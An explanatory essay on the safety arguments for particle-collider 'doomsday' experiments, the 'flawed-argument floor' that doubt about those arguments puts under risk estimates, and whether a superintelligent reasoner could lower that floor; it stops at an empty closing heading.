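# Can a superintelligence make a doomsday experiment safer than the chance that its safety argument is wrong?

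## Doomsday experiments and the arguments that they are safe

A doomsday experiment is one that could destroy the Earth, or everything its effects can reach, if some physical hypothesis were true. Most of the concern has been about particle colliders, which smash protons or atomic nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started up at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, and before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, physicists wrote reports explaining why the machine would not destroy the world. Both colliders have since run without causing such a disaster.

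The safety argument for a doomsday experiment combines theory, modelling and calculation to try to show that the experiment will not cause disaster. It usually concludes that disaster is very improbable or impossible. But physicists make mistakes, and the chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument may be much larger than the chance of disaster it estimates. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes, but it is not obvious that it would make few enough to solve this problem.

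Public alarm about colliders began in 1999 with a reply that was meant to reassure. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the affair, the physicist Frank Wilczek answered a magazine letter about black holes at RHIC by calling them not credible. He then added, apparently as an afterthought, that the collider might conceivably produce "strangelets", lumps of a new stable form of matter. He thought a strangelet disaster was also "not plausible", but questions about RHIC's safety multiplied in the media. Wilczek was later one of the four panel members who wrote the official answer, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*.

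### Three ways an experiment might end the world

**Vacuum decay.** Physicists describe the world as a set of fields filling all of space. The vacuum appears to be the arrangement of those fields with the lowest energy, but it may be only metastable, which means stable against small disturbances but not in the state of lowest energy, like a ball resting in a dip partway down a hillside. The most likely source of this instability is the Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass. If the field in some small region got over the lip of the dip, or through it by quantum tunnelling, a bubble of lower-energy vacuum would form. A very small bubble would shrink away, because its surface takes more energy to form than its interior releases, but a larger one would grow. *Gravitational effects on and of vacuum decay* (Coleman and De Luccia, 1980) describes how such a bubble would accelerate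 almost immediately to nearly the speed of light and keep expanding, converting everything it met. Inside it, particles would have different masses and atoms could not exist. An experiment might start the process by concentrating enough energy, in the right form, in a small enough space. The theory is still developing. *Researcher Helps Show Why the Universe May Be Stuck in Place* (Dunbar, 2026) reports a study suggesting that quantum effects may lock the universe into its present state.

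**Strange matter.** Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain strange quarks, in roughly equal numbers, and in 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. Nuclei would not readily turn into it by themselves, because many of their quarks would have to change type at the same moment. A ready-made strangelet, a small piece of strange matter, could get round that obstacle. In the sequence Jaffe and colleagues described, a collision makes a small strangelet with negative electric charge, which survives for more than about a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to come to rest in the machine's shielding. A positively charged nucleus there captures it, and the two react, releasing energy. The strangelet absorbs several protons and neutrons, which make its charge positive, and then absorbs electrons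 until its charge is negative again and it can react with another nucleus. Growth would be exponential, at least until the heat began to drive the surrounding material away, and would continue until no material remained. A positive strangelet would do no harm, because it would surround itself with electrons like any other nucleus. The panel thought a negative one extremely unlikely, but admitted that if a collider did make one, they knew of "no absolute barrier" to its growth.

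**A stable microscopic black hole.** Under Einstein's general relativity, gravity between particles is far too weak for a collider to make a black hole. Some theories add extra dimensions of space that would make gravity much stronger at very short distances, in which case the LHC might make tiny ones. Physicists expect any such hole to vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds by giving off Hawking radiation, the particles that quantum theory predicts black holes emit. A hole could cause a disaster only if it did not vanish, and Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, a report CERN commissioned, pointed out that this would violate basic principles of quantum mechanics, general relativity or both. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes*, examined what would happen if a hole were stable anyway.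 If it moved slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it, it would settle inside the planet and absorb matter, at first on a subatomic scale and later in a steady inward flow. If the extra dimensions change gravity only at distances below about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), the Sun would die before the hole destroyed the Earth. If they act over longer distances, the hole could destroy the Earth sooner, but then cosmic rays, the fast particles that constantly strike everything in space, would have made the same kind of holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars and destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

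### What a safety argument looks like

The shortest argument that RHIC is safe concerns vacuum decay. In theory, a bubble, once formed, spreads at about the speed of light, so if one had formed close enough for light to have reached the Earth by now, we would not be here. Heavy nuclei among the cosmic rays have been colliding for billions of years, and Jaffe and colleagues used a natural collision of two iron nuclei, at RHIC's energy or above, as a model for a collision of two gold nuclei inside the machine. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had estimated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ such natural collisions had occurred within range. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in its lifetime. Dividing the second number by the first puts the probability of disaster below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

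In a different model, the panel counted only collisions between nuclei roughly as heavy as gold, and the limit rose to 2 × 10⁻²⁶, still tiny but ten billion times weaker. Such nuclei are rare among cosmic rays, and nobody had measured them at the relevant energies, so the panel extrapolated from lower energies.

For strangelets, the panel could also argue from how colliders build up clumps of nuclear matter. Data from a lower-energy accelerator suggested that each extra proton or neutron makes a clump about 50 times rarer, and physicists had estimated a further factor of five for each strange quark. A dangerous strangelet with the mass of 20 protons and a charge of −1 would need 22 strange quarks. Multiplying these factors gives about one such strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions, or a probability of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ over the life of RHIC. The physicists who devised the rule meant it for ordinary nuclei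 and their close relatives, and nobody has ever seen a strangelet to check it against. The panel thought the rule was cautious, because it leaves out how hard it would be for a clump of ordinary particles to reorganize into strange matter. Still, every one of these limits depends on some physics assumptions, and the panel wrote that no limit is possible "if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions".

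### Credence, chance and very small numbers

A probability of 10⁻³⁶ is one in a trillion trillion trillion, and each step in the exponent is a factor of ten. Vacuum physics gives far smaller probabilities. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* reported a 2017 calculation that put the chance of a natural bubble having reached us by now at one in 10⁶⁰⁶. A 2024 calculation using more precise measurements put it at one in 10⁸⁶⁸, smaller by a factor of 10²⁶². Both results assume that the Standard Model, the current theory of particle physics, still holds at energies far beyond anything physicists have tested.

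How much to trust that assumption is a question of credence, the probability that a reasoner gives a claim on its evidence. Credence differs from physical chance, which is a property of the process itself. A radioactive atom has some chance of decaying in the next hour whether or not anyone is watching. Once a coin has landed under a cup, the outcome is settled, but someone who has not looked should still have a credence of one half in heads. Similarly, the claim that the vacuum is metastable is already true or false, so a credence of 50% in it describes what someone knows about the vacuum.

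A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. An engineer may calculate that a bridge has one chance in a million of collapsing this year, given that the steel meets its specification. If the supplier has been cheating, the calculation is no guide to whether the bridge will stand. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this idea to safety reports. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the safety argument is sound, a report can supply only P(X given A). Anyone deciding whether to run the experiment needs P(X), which can be much larger because the argument may be flawed.

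When the evidence is a record without failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If each trial has an unknown probability p of failing, the chance that n comparable, independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n when n is large. A lift that has made 300 trips without a fault could still have a fault rate of 1% per trip, but if the rate were much higher, a record that clean would occur less than one time in twenty. Applied to Hut and Rees's 10⁴⁷ collisions, the rule gives an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ per collision, or 6 × 10⁻³⁶ for all of RHIC, three times the panel's figure. The assumptions that the trials are comparable and independent are more open to dispute than the arithmetic, because if the natural collisions differ from the artificial ones in some way that matters, n could be zero.

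### Why the question differs for a superintelligence

A superintelligence is far better than the best humans at every kind of thinking, but has only finite evidence and computing power. It could catch mistakes that a panel of four would miss, and work through theories that physicists have lacked the time or ability to invent. It would still have to learn the laws of nature from observations.

A superintelligence might also want to run experiments that have no natural precedent. Much of the reassurance about human colliders comes from similar collisions having already happened in nature. *Destroying the universe*, an online essay on whether a civilization could set off vacuum decay deliberately, describes the limits of that reassurance. Cosmic rays have tested collisions between two particles at energies well above the LHC's. Collisions of three particles at higher energies are very rare in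 nature, and collisions of many have never happened, so an engineered many-particle collision would have no natural record. Neither would a collision between two particles at the Planck energy, where quantum effects of gravity become strong and the Standard Model stops giving sensible answers. With existing methods, that would take an accelerator somewhat shorter than the radius of the Milky Way. The essay considers it very unlikely that a civilization could set off vacuum decay with the resources of the solar system, but gives a credence of about 25% that an advanced civilization could do so by some route. A superintelligence could therefore be the reasoner best equipped to write a safety argument, while also having the greatest need for one that doesn't rely on natural precedent.

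### What physicists think unlimited technology could do

In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) report what they believe was the first structured expert survey of its kind. They identified 105 researchers with the right expertise and got 20 replies, 85% of them from people who had published on vacuum decay. Asked how likely it is that our vacuum is only metastable, the respondents gave a mean of 45.6%, though hardly anyone reached a figure like that by reasoning. Seven answered between 0 and 10%, six answered 50%, often to say that nobody can know, and seven answered between 70 and 95%. Most agreed that the Standard Model predicts metastability but probably fails or needs changing at very high energies, but they disagreed about what to conclude from this.

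The next question was how likely it is, if the vacuum is metastable, that "arbitrarily advanced technology" could reliably induce its decay, on purpose or by accident. The reported mean was 18.8%, and answers were more sharply divided than on the previous question. Eleven of the 20 respondents said 0%. Four of them argued that decay would already have happened, either in the hot early universe or in some natural event during the billions of years since. Three thought the process would require too much energy or contradict quantum field theory, and two thought an experiment would act only locally and leave the Higgs vacuum unchanged. Five respondents said 90 to 100%, arguing that a sufficiently motivated civilization with unlimited technology can do anything the laws of physics permit. They suggested accelerators as large as the Sun and artificial black holes, among other means. One person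 said 10%, and another said 50% and called the question pure speculation.

These figures are inconsistent. Five replies of at least 90%, plus the 10% and the 50%, put the mean at 25.5% or higher, and Stone and colleagues describe only 18 of the 20 replies. The split is a better guide than the mean. Inexperience may not explain the split. In *Vacuum Decay*, a forum version of the results, Stone, Wright and Saleh report that the mean rises to 36.3% among respondents who had published on the subject and rated their own assessment highly, but there were so few of them that this is weak evidence. The word "reliably" also matters, because a physicist could think that no technology would reliably trigger decay and still allow a small chance of an accident, which is the kind of risk a safety argument has to exclude.

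Stone and colleagues did not claim that their findings represent the views of the profession. They did not press respondents on the central disagreement, which is whether everything technology could do has already happened in nature. They also suspected that some people had lowered their answers, probably unconsciously, for fear of headlines about dangerous colliders. Several physicists had declined to take part for that reason. The team stated that the findings have no bearing on the safety of existing or planned physics facilities. The answers are consistent with that statement, since the technologies respondents had in mind are nowhere near being built.

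Some experiments would create conditions with no known precedent in nature. For these, the question is whether a superintelligence could use better theory, machine-checked proofs and redundant derivations to make the risk it should believe in as small as the risk it calculates. The chance that it is wrong about unknown physics might keep the risk it should believe in much higher.

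## How a possible flaw in the argument sets a floor under the risk

Suppose physicists conclude that a proposed experiment has one chance in a billion of destroying the Earth. In giving that figure, they assume their safety argument is sound. Ord and colleagues showed how to allow for the possibility that the argument is flawed, using only the basic rules of probability.

### The formula

The catastrophe X can happen in two ways. Either the argument is sound (A) and the catastrophe happens anyway, or the argument is flawed (not-A) and the catastrophe happens. These exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

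P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not-A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, times the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each term gives the formula:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

The physicists have supplied only P(X given A), which is 10⁻⁹. For the sake of an example, Ord and colleagues took the chance that the argument is flawed to be one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed to be one in a thousand as well. Then:

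P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, a thousand times the physicists' figure of one in a billion, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed.

The second term is the flawed-argument floor, because P(X) cannot be lower than this term, however small the first becomes. If the physicists refined their calculation to give 10⁻³⁶ instead of 10⁻⁹, P(X) would fall only from 1.001 in a million to 1.000 in a million. Even an argument that the catastrophe is impossible would set only P(X given A) to zero and leave the floor unchanged. The floor matters little for everyday risks. An extra one in 100,000 raises a risk of 10% only to 10.001%, but it doubles a risk of 0.001%.

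The floor is the product of two numbers, and one, P(not-A), the chance that the argument is flawed, is easy to mistake for the risk itself. Ronald Bailey's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, a Reason magazine article about the LHC, carries a correction to its headline. Ord had told Bailey that he put the overall chance of disaster between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The headline's figure would have been reasonable for the chance of a flaw, but it was too high for the chance of disaster.

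P(not-A) puts an upper limit on the risk. Since P(X given not-A) cannot be more than 1, P(X) cannot be more than P(X given A) + P(not-A). Johnson (2017) uses P(not-A) this way in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a legal scholar's account of how courts should handle dangerous experiments. Johnson treats the chance that the LHC's safety assessment is flawed as most of the "total ceiling on risk", and adds that a wrong assessment would not make the collider dangerous. In the example above, someone who refused to guess P(X given not-A) would know only that the risk was between almost nothing and about one in a thousand.

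The distinction also affects what the paper can be used to show. On the Wikipedia talk page *Talk:Safety of high-energy particle collision experiments*, a contributor writing as one of the paper's co-authors complained that Wikipedia's article slightly misrepresented them. The contributor wrote that they were criticizing the risk assessment, not arguing that there was a relevant risk.

### What remains when an argument fails

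P(X given not-A) is the harder number to choose. Alexander's (2010) blog post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* helps with this choice by making the same case in everyday terms. In his example, a forecaster's election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. That is the confidence inside the argument. The confidence outside it, which someone should use when betting, has to be lower because programmers write bugs and political scientists get confused more often than once in a billion times.

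If the model is worthless, a reader goes back to whatever probability they would have assigned without it, perhaps 50%. This is true even if a bug was just as likely to make the forecast too low as too high, because only good evidence can justify moving from 50% to somewhere near 999,999,999 in a billion.

If a failed argument is no evidence either way, P(X given not-A) is people's credence in disaster before they heard the argument. Someone who is 99% sure that the argument is sound can then lower their credence in disaster by a factor of 100 at most, even if the calculation gives 10⁻²⁰. This rule is only approximate, since an argument with a small gap may still be good evidence of safety. A failed argument can also make disaster look more likely than before, for instance if the flaw is that it left out a dangerous process.

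Starting credences differ because P(X given not-A) is a sum over all the ways the world might be if the argument is wrong. Most of these are harmless, but a few may be what *Small Theories and Large Risks* (Ćirković, 2012) calls "small" theories, which are improbable but predict catastrophe with high probability. If one such theory made disaster certain, and a reasoner would give it a credence of one in a thousand after learning that the safety argument had failed, it would account for the whole 10⁻³ in the example.

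### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues also divided P(A) into parts by where an argument can go wrong. For example, to work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity, such as Newton's or Einstein's. They then need a model of the case, which means setting the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies involved and deciding what to leave out, such as the other planets or the asteroid's inner structure. Finally, they have to do the calculations.

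The theory and the model only have to be adequate, meaning that they predict the relevant features as precisely as the problem requires, even if they aren't perfectly correct. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many purposes but fails for the orbits of electrons in atoms.

Each part has failed in practice. A calculation error lost NASA a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and the software it worked with expected metric ones. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics but made a model error by leaving out the contribution of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's loss of heat to estimate its age at only 20 to 40 million years, partly because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet from inside. Ord and colleagues counted this as a theory error, because the physics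 of the day gave little hint of this heat source.

An earlier version of the argument covered only errors in theory. *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog from shortly before the LHC started, observed that late nineteenth-century physicists would have given no chance at all to an experiment bending space and time, and would have been as certain as the LHC's directors were. The post added that physicists already know their present theories are wrong somewhere, because relativity and quantum mechanics do not fit together, and claimed that the real chance of disaster was therefore "clearly higher" than the official one. Including errors in models and calculations broadens the argument, which matters here because a superintelligence might be able to remove some kinds of error and not others.

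If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct, the chance that the whole argument is sound is:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C)

The middle term is P(M given T) rather than P(M) because the theory and the model can fail together. Kelvin's model of a cooling Earth left out heat from radioactivity because his theory gave him no reason to include it. The boundary between theory errors and model errors also moves over time, so a geologist who left out radioactivity today would be making a model error.

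Ord and colleagues treated the calculations as independent of the model, because a sum can be right whatever it describes. This is reasonable for arithmetic but less so for computer simulations. A simulation replaces smooth equations with values at separate points on a grid, and whether that is accurate enough depends on the equations, and so on the model. Ord and colleagues also warn that modellers tend to reach the answer they expect. Someone who expects a collider to be safe may both choose a reassuring model and stop checking the sums once they give the expected answer, so the modeller's expectations can also link errors in the two.

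Each of the three parts can go wrong in many places. One analysis of the strangelet risk at RHIC needed around 30 steps. Ord and colleagues estimated that if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of a modelling or calculation error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

### Objections to the floor

Doubt about the safety argument raises the estimated risk, even though a flaw might have hidden the fact that the experiment is even safer. Ord and colleagues argued that doubt about most arguments might move an estimate either way, but that these arguments give extremely low probabilities, and there is far more room above 10⁻⁹ than below it. The formula supports them. P(X) is a weighted average of P(X given A) and P(X given not-A), so it is higher than the calculated risk whenever P(X given not-A) is higher. That is almost always true of a doomsday experiment, though it can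 fail elsewhere. For example, a ticket in a fair lottery with a billion players has one chance in a billion of winning, and learning that the draw is rigged doesn't change that estimate if there is no reason to think it was rigged for that ticket.

The answer does not establish how much the risk rises. Schneier on Security's *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a post announcing the paper on a security expert's blog, drew several comments on this point. One reader imagined publishing a paper showing that he would not be impaled by a pink unicorn. If one paper in 10,000 is wrong, he wrote, it does not follow that he has a 0.01% chance of impalement. This is correct, and it is why the second factor is needed. Another reader replied that the unicorn example is reassuring only because every reasonable alternative theory also makes impalement extremely unlikely, and that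 nobody can assume this about a new experiment without looking at the alternatives.

Other readers complained that both factors are practically unknowable, and that multiplying guesses produces uninformative answers. One added that published error rates come from papers in general, while the LHC's safety reports had received unusual scrutiny. Ord and colleagues accepted much of this. They wrote that we have "very little idea" what value to give P(X given not-A), and said their numbers were only illustrations. But leaving out the second term because its value is unknown amounts to setting it to zero, a much bolder guess than any of theirs.

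A more pessimistic objection is that some doubt about an argument always remains, so no argument could be good enough. Ord and colleagues agreed that the doubt never disappears, but pointed out that a second, independent argument reduces it because both would have to fail. A small floor may then be acceptable, depending on what is at stake. This reply is right in principle. If two arguments each have one chance in a thousand of being flawed and are fully independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If half the flaws in one would also ruin the other, the chance is about one in two thousand. The second argument could therefore reduce the chance of failure by a factor of a thousand or a factor of two, and we can't tell which from the formula.

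Then there is the worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, including dropping a pencil. One of Schneier's readers made the point with the "pencilet", a hypothetical particle that turns all matter into pencils if anyone drops a pencil hard enough. He gave the physicists one chance in 10,000 of being wrong about it, gave pencilets one chance in ten of being real if so, multiplied by six billion people and announced that the expected deaths were in the millions. (They come to 60,000, so the parody contains a calculation error of its own.)

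Ord and colleagues had already replied that, without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world as dropping it, so the two risks balance. This means the risk is no reason to hold on to the pencil, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. A similar balance might also apply to colliders. Another of the blog's readers suggested that failing to run the LHC could cause human extinction too, if physics discovered there turned out to be essential for survival.

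A better answer to the pencilet is that one in ten is absurdly high, because a flaw in some physicist's argument against pencilets would leave all the other reasons for disbelieving in them intact. It is just as absurd to give every frightening idea a standard minimum probability. A commenter on *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested a one in a thousand chance that the LHC would destroy the Earth, based on how often a small minority of scientists turns out to be right. Another objected that there could be more than a thousand such theories, each excluding the others, so their probabilities would add up to more than 1. P(X given not-A) has to come from the details of the particular experiment. Ord and colleagues also claimed that their method could give wrong conclusions only if decision theory itself were flawed. That is too strong, because a bad input can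 also produce a wrong conclusion.

Finally, the paper's argument might be flawed too. Ord and colleagues welcomed this objection and calculated its effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. The report's figure was 10⁻⁹ and theirs was 10⁻⁶, so the combined figure is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷. Even someone who thinks they are probably wrong should therefore put the risk at about a hundred times the report's figure.

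This is their most convincing reply because it applies the formula to itself and gets a sensible answer, but it depends on how strong the doubt is. A reader who was 99.9% sure that they were wrong would end up at about 2 × 10⁻⁹, only twice the report's figure. Such averages are also very sensitive to high risk estimates. If the same reader gave 1% credence to a critic who put the risk at one in a hundred, the combined figure would rise to one in 10,000.

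### Does the floor apply to a superintelligence?

The claim that even a superintelligence cannot escape the floor rests on three premises:

1. Every estimate of a risk is conditional on the argument behind it.
2. No reasoner can bring P(not-A) to zero.
3. P(X given not-A) is not negligible.

It is hard to dispute that estimates are conditional. A superintelligence could report P(X) with its own doubts included, which human panels have mostly not done. Ord and colleagues encourage authors to allow for errors in parts of their arguments, but note that no argument can allow fully for its own failure. That would take a higher-level argument, which could also be wrong. This regress does no harm if each level adds less doubt than the one before, but the estimate remains conditional at every level.

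The premise about P(not-A) is probably true but establishes very little, because a probability can be extremely small without being zero. *Advancing Certainty*, another LessWrong post, argues that people use past mistakes too freely as a reason for doubt. In its view, the belief that one's model has at least some chance of being wrong needs reasons like any other belief. Once people have found Kelvin's mistake, they can avoid repeating it, much as programmers debug software, and old failures become weaker evidence about new predictions. In the comments, a reader who thought that humans should not assign probabilities below their own error rate made an exception for AI, suggesting that probabilities below 10⁻⁵ might be reasonable for a machine with good enough hardware.

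Correcting Kelvin's mistake protects later physicists only from that mistake. Kelvin couldn't have found the missing source of heat just by checking his reasoning, because someone first had to discover radioactivity. A superintelligence's good hardware would mainly prevent calculation errors, so the part of P(not-A) due to those errors might be far lower than for a human panel, while the part due to undiscovered physics might not be much lower.

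Whether P(X given not-A) is negligible depends on the experiment. It surely is for dropping a pencil. It may well be for an experiment whose conditions have already occurred many times in nature, because that record would still be reassuring if the theory failed. The premise that P(X given not-A) is not negligible is most plausible for experiments that create conditions with no known precedent.

Even if all three premises are true, they may make little practical difference. The most recent calculation put the chance that a natural vacuum bubble has reached us at one in 10⁸⁶⁸. If a superintelligence had only a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of being wrong about a number like that, and an even chance of causing disaster if it was wrong, the floor would be far above the calculated risk but still far too low to worry anyone. So it is easy to show that a superintelligence should believe the risk is higher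 than it calculates, but much harder to show that the difference should affect what it does.

"Floor" can mean three things here. The floor for one argument is what the formula gives for a particular safety report, and anyone can get below it by finding a better argument or adding another. The floor for one reasoner is the doubt that remains after a physicist, a panel or a superintelligence has used every argument and check available to it. The floor for any possible reasoner is the doubt that would remain however intelligent the reasoner was, even with all the evidence anyone could collect without running the experiment.

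Ord and colleagues established that there is a floor under the risk for a given argument. Human error rates help to show how low human reasoners can bring that floor, but they cannot establish a floor for every possible reasoner, because they only describe humans. Establishing one would require a reason why the available evidence leaves dangerous theories open.

All of these floors apply to a reasoner's credence in disaster, not to the physical chance of disaster, so a reasoner can have a floor even if the experiment is perfectly safe. If the experiment is dangerous, a superintelligence might discover this and end up with a much higher credence than a weaker reasoner. The question of how far the floor can fall is about experiments that are safe.

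### A starting ledger

Suppose a calculation error, a model error and a theory error each have a one in a thousand chance of occurring, and that if any of them occurs, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand.

| Kind of error | Chance of the error | Chance of disaster if it occurs | Contribution to the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Model | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
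| Theory | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Any of them | about 3 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | about 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them, and they are equal only to make it easy to see the effect of changing one. The chance that all three parts are sound is 0.999³, or about 0.997, so the chance of a flaw somewhere is about 0.003. Multiplying that by the one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if there is a flaw gives a floor of about three in a million. Each row has its own entry for the chance of disaster because a misplaced decimal point and an undiscovered law of nature may not be equally dangerous.

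On these figures, a superintelligence that made no calculation errors but was otherwise no better than a human panel would lower the floor only from three in a million to two in a million. If it instead made as many errors as the panel, but could show that disaster would be a thousand times less likely after any of them, the floor would fall to three in a billion.

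## How often careful arguments turn out to be wrong

The one-in-a-thousand chances in the ledger are guesses. Past arguments offer some evidence about what the real figures might be, and the first two examples are predictions about nuclear bombs.

### Two nuclear predictions

The atomic bomb seems to have been the first doomsday experiment that physicists investigated seriously. In the 1940s, some of those working on it at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, worried that the heat of an explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing heat that would cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. After the first bombs had exploded, the Los Alamos report *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller (1946), set out the case that this would not happen.

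In "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946), Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy that the air's electrons would radiate away. If the losses are greater at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed that any two that touched would react. Wherever else they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made ignition seem more likely. The calculated losses were still greater. But they mentioned a "distant probability" that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and they called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

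The mathematician Richard Hamming had the same worry when a physicist asked him to check a calculation of this risk. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* (Branwen, 2012) quotes his recollection of the exchange. Hamming reported that the arithmetic seemed correct, but that he did not know about the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen, since no experiments were possible at the energies involved. The physicist replied that he wanted Hamming to check the arithmetic, not the physics.

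Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly told an interviewer in 1959 that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in LA-602 that could produce this figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested to Kent through a colleague that Compton had made it up. The atmosphere did not burn, so LA-602's conclusion was right. But this is weak evidence that such arguments are reliable, because a flawed argument can also have a true conclusion.

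The hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons in March 1954, though its designers had predicted 6 to 7, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Ord and colleagues gave a wider range for the prediction. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, put the number of islanders overexposed to radiation at about 665. A later test in the same series, Castle Romeo, released 11 megatons, three times the prediction according to *The Black Hole Case*.

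Lithium-7 made up most of the lithium in the bomb but added little to the yield, according to Bates and Chadwick (2024) in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. They therefore reject the explanation in most accounts, including Ord and colleagues', which blame the designers for neglecting it. Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes, and Livermore, the other main American weapons design laboratory, got similar results with its own codes. The usual explanation was plausible because fast neutrons hitting lithium-7 produce tritium, a fusion fuel, and between March and July 1954 Los Alamos scientists raised their estimate of how readily this happens by a factor of more than six. Bates and Chadwick could only speculate about the real cause, perhaps a wrong description of how the bomb's materials behave under extreme conditions, and thought it might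 never be fully understood.

Castle Bravo was a real failure, but it is unclear whether to call it a model error or a calculation error. The case also weakens the comparison with debugging in *Advancing Certainty*. Correcting a mistake makes later arguments safer only if people have identified the right mistake, and experts on Castle Bravo had probably identified the wrong one for decades.

Neither case gives an error rate. Calculating one would require counting all comparable predictions, including the correct ones that everyone has forgotten.

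### A collider bound and its corrections

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to put an upper limit on the strangelet risk at RHIC without relying on a theory of how strangelets form. Cosmic rays hit the Moon with enough energy to reproduce RHIC's collisions, but a strangelet made there would move at nearly the speed of light and probably break up before it could do harm. RHIC's beams, however, meet head-on, which could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Dar and colleagues therefore used the rare head-on collisions between two cosmic rays in open space.

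They estimated how often heavy nuclei collide in this way, and assumed that any slow strangelet would survive, stay near where it formed and eventually become part of a new star. It would then convert the star into strange matter, causing an explosion like a supernova. Astronomers would have noticed if such explosions had raised the supernova rate by half, so the chance of making a dangerous strangelet had to be below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. RHIC would produce 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, which gives a risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year.

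Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent pointed out that this does not follow. If the risk were at their limit, RHIC would produce one dangerous strangelet on average over 500 million years, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%.

The official RHIC panel, Jaffe and colleagues, made worse mistakes in the first version of its review. It described the same limit as 10⁸ times lower than safety required, although a risk 10⁸ times higher would probably have destroyed the Earth within five years. It also wrote that a limit of about one in 10,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticized these comments, the panel removed them and recalculated its limits. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version.

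Kent's published paper also mistakenly gave one of the panel's limits as twice its correct value. He corrected it only in 2015, after the legal scholar Eric Johnson queried the figure. None of these slips affected the physics, but they all appeared in papers about the risk of destroying the Earth, where people had strong reason to be careful.

Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, also identified possible weak points in the physics of the supernova argument. Dar and colleagues had assumed that strangelets moving at less than a tenth of the speed of light would survive collisions with hydrogen in space. Their limit depends on the cube of this speed, so if the true threshold were ten times lower, the limit would be a thousand times weaker. Strangelets might also last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. They could then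 destroy the Earth, but almost all of those in space would decay before they reached a star. Kent did not think either possibility was likely, but he argued that even a one-in-a-million chance of error was "alarmingly high" when the result might be a global catastrophe.

Ord and colleagues used the supernova argument, a 30-step analysis, to show how small chances of error add up. RHIC had been running for five years before anyone pointed out that its safety case ignored an observer selection effect. Johnson describes how the safety case for the LHC also changed over time. In 1999 physicists gave assurances that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC might make them if space has extra dimensions. CERN's 2003 safety report then argued that any black holes would evaporate through Hawking radiation. A pioneer of black-hole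 evaporation theory questioned this in 2004, and CERN commissioned new arguments. Four engineering reviews also missed a simpler problem, a design fault that made one of the LHC's magnet units explode during a test in 2007.

### Counting errors in published work

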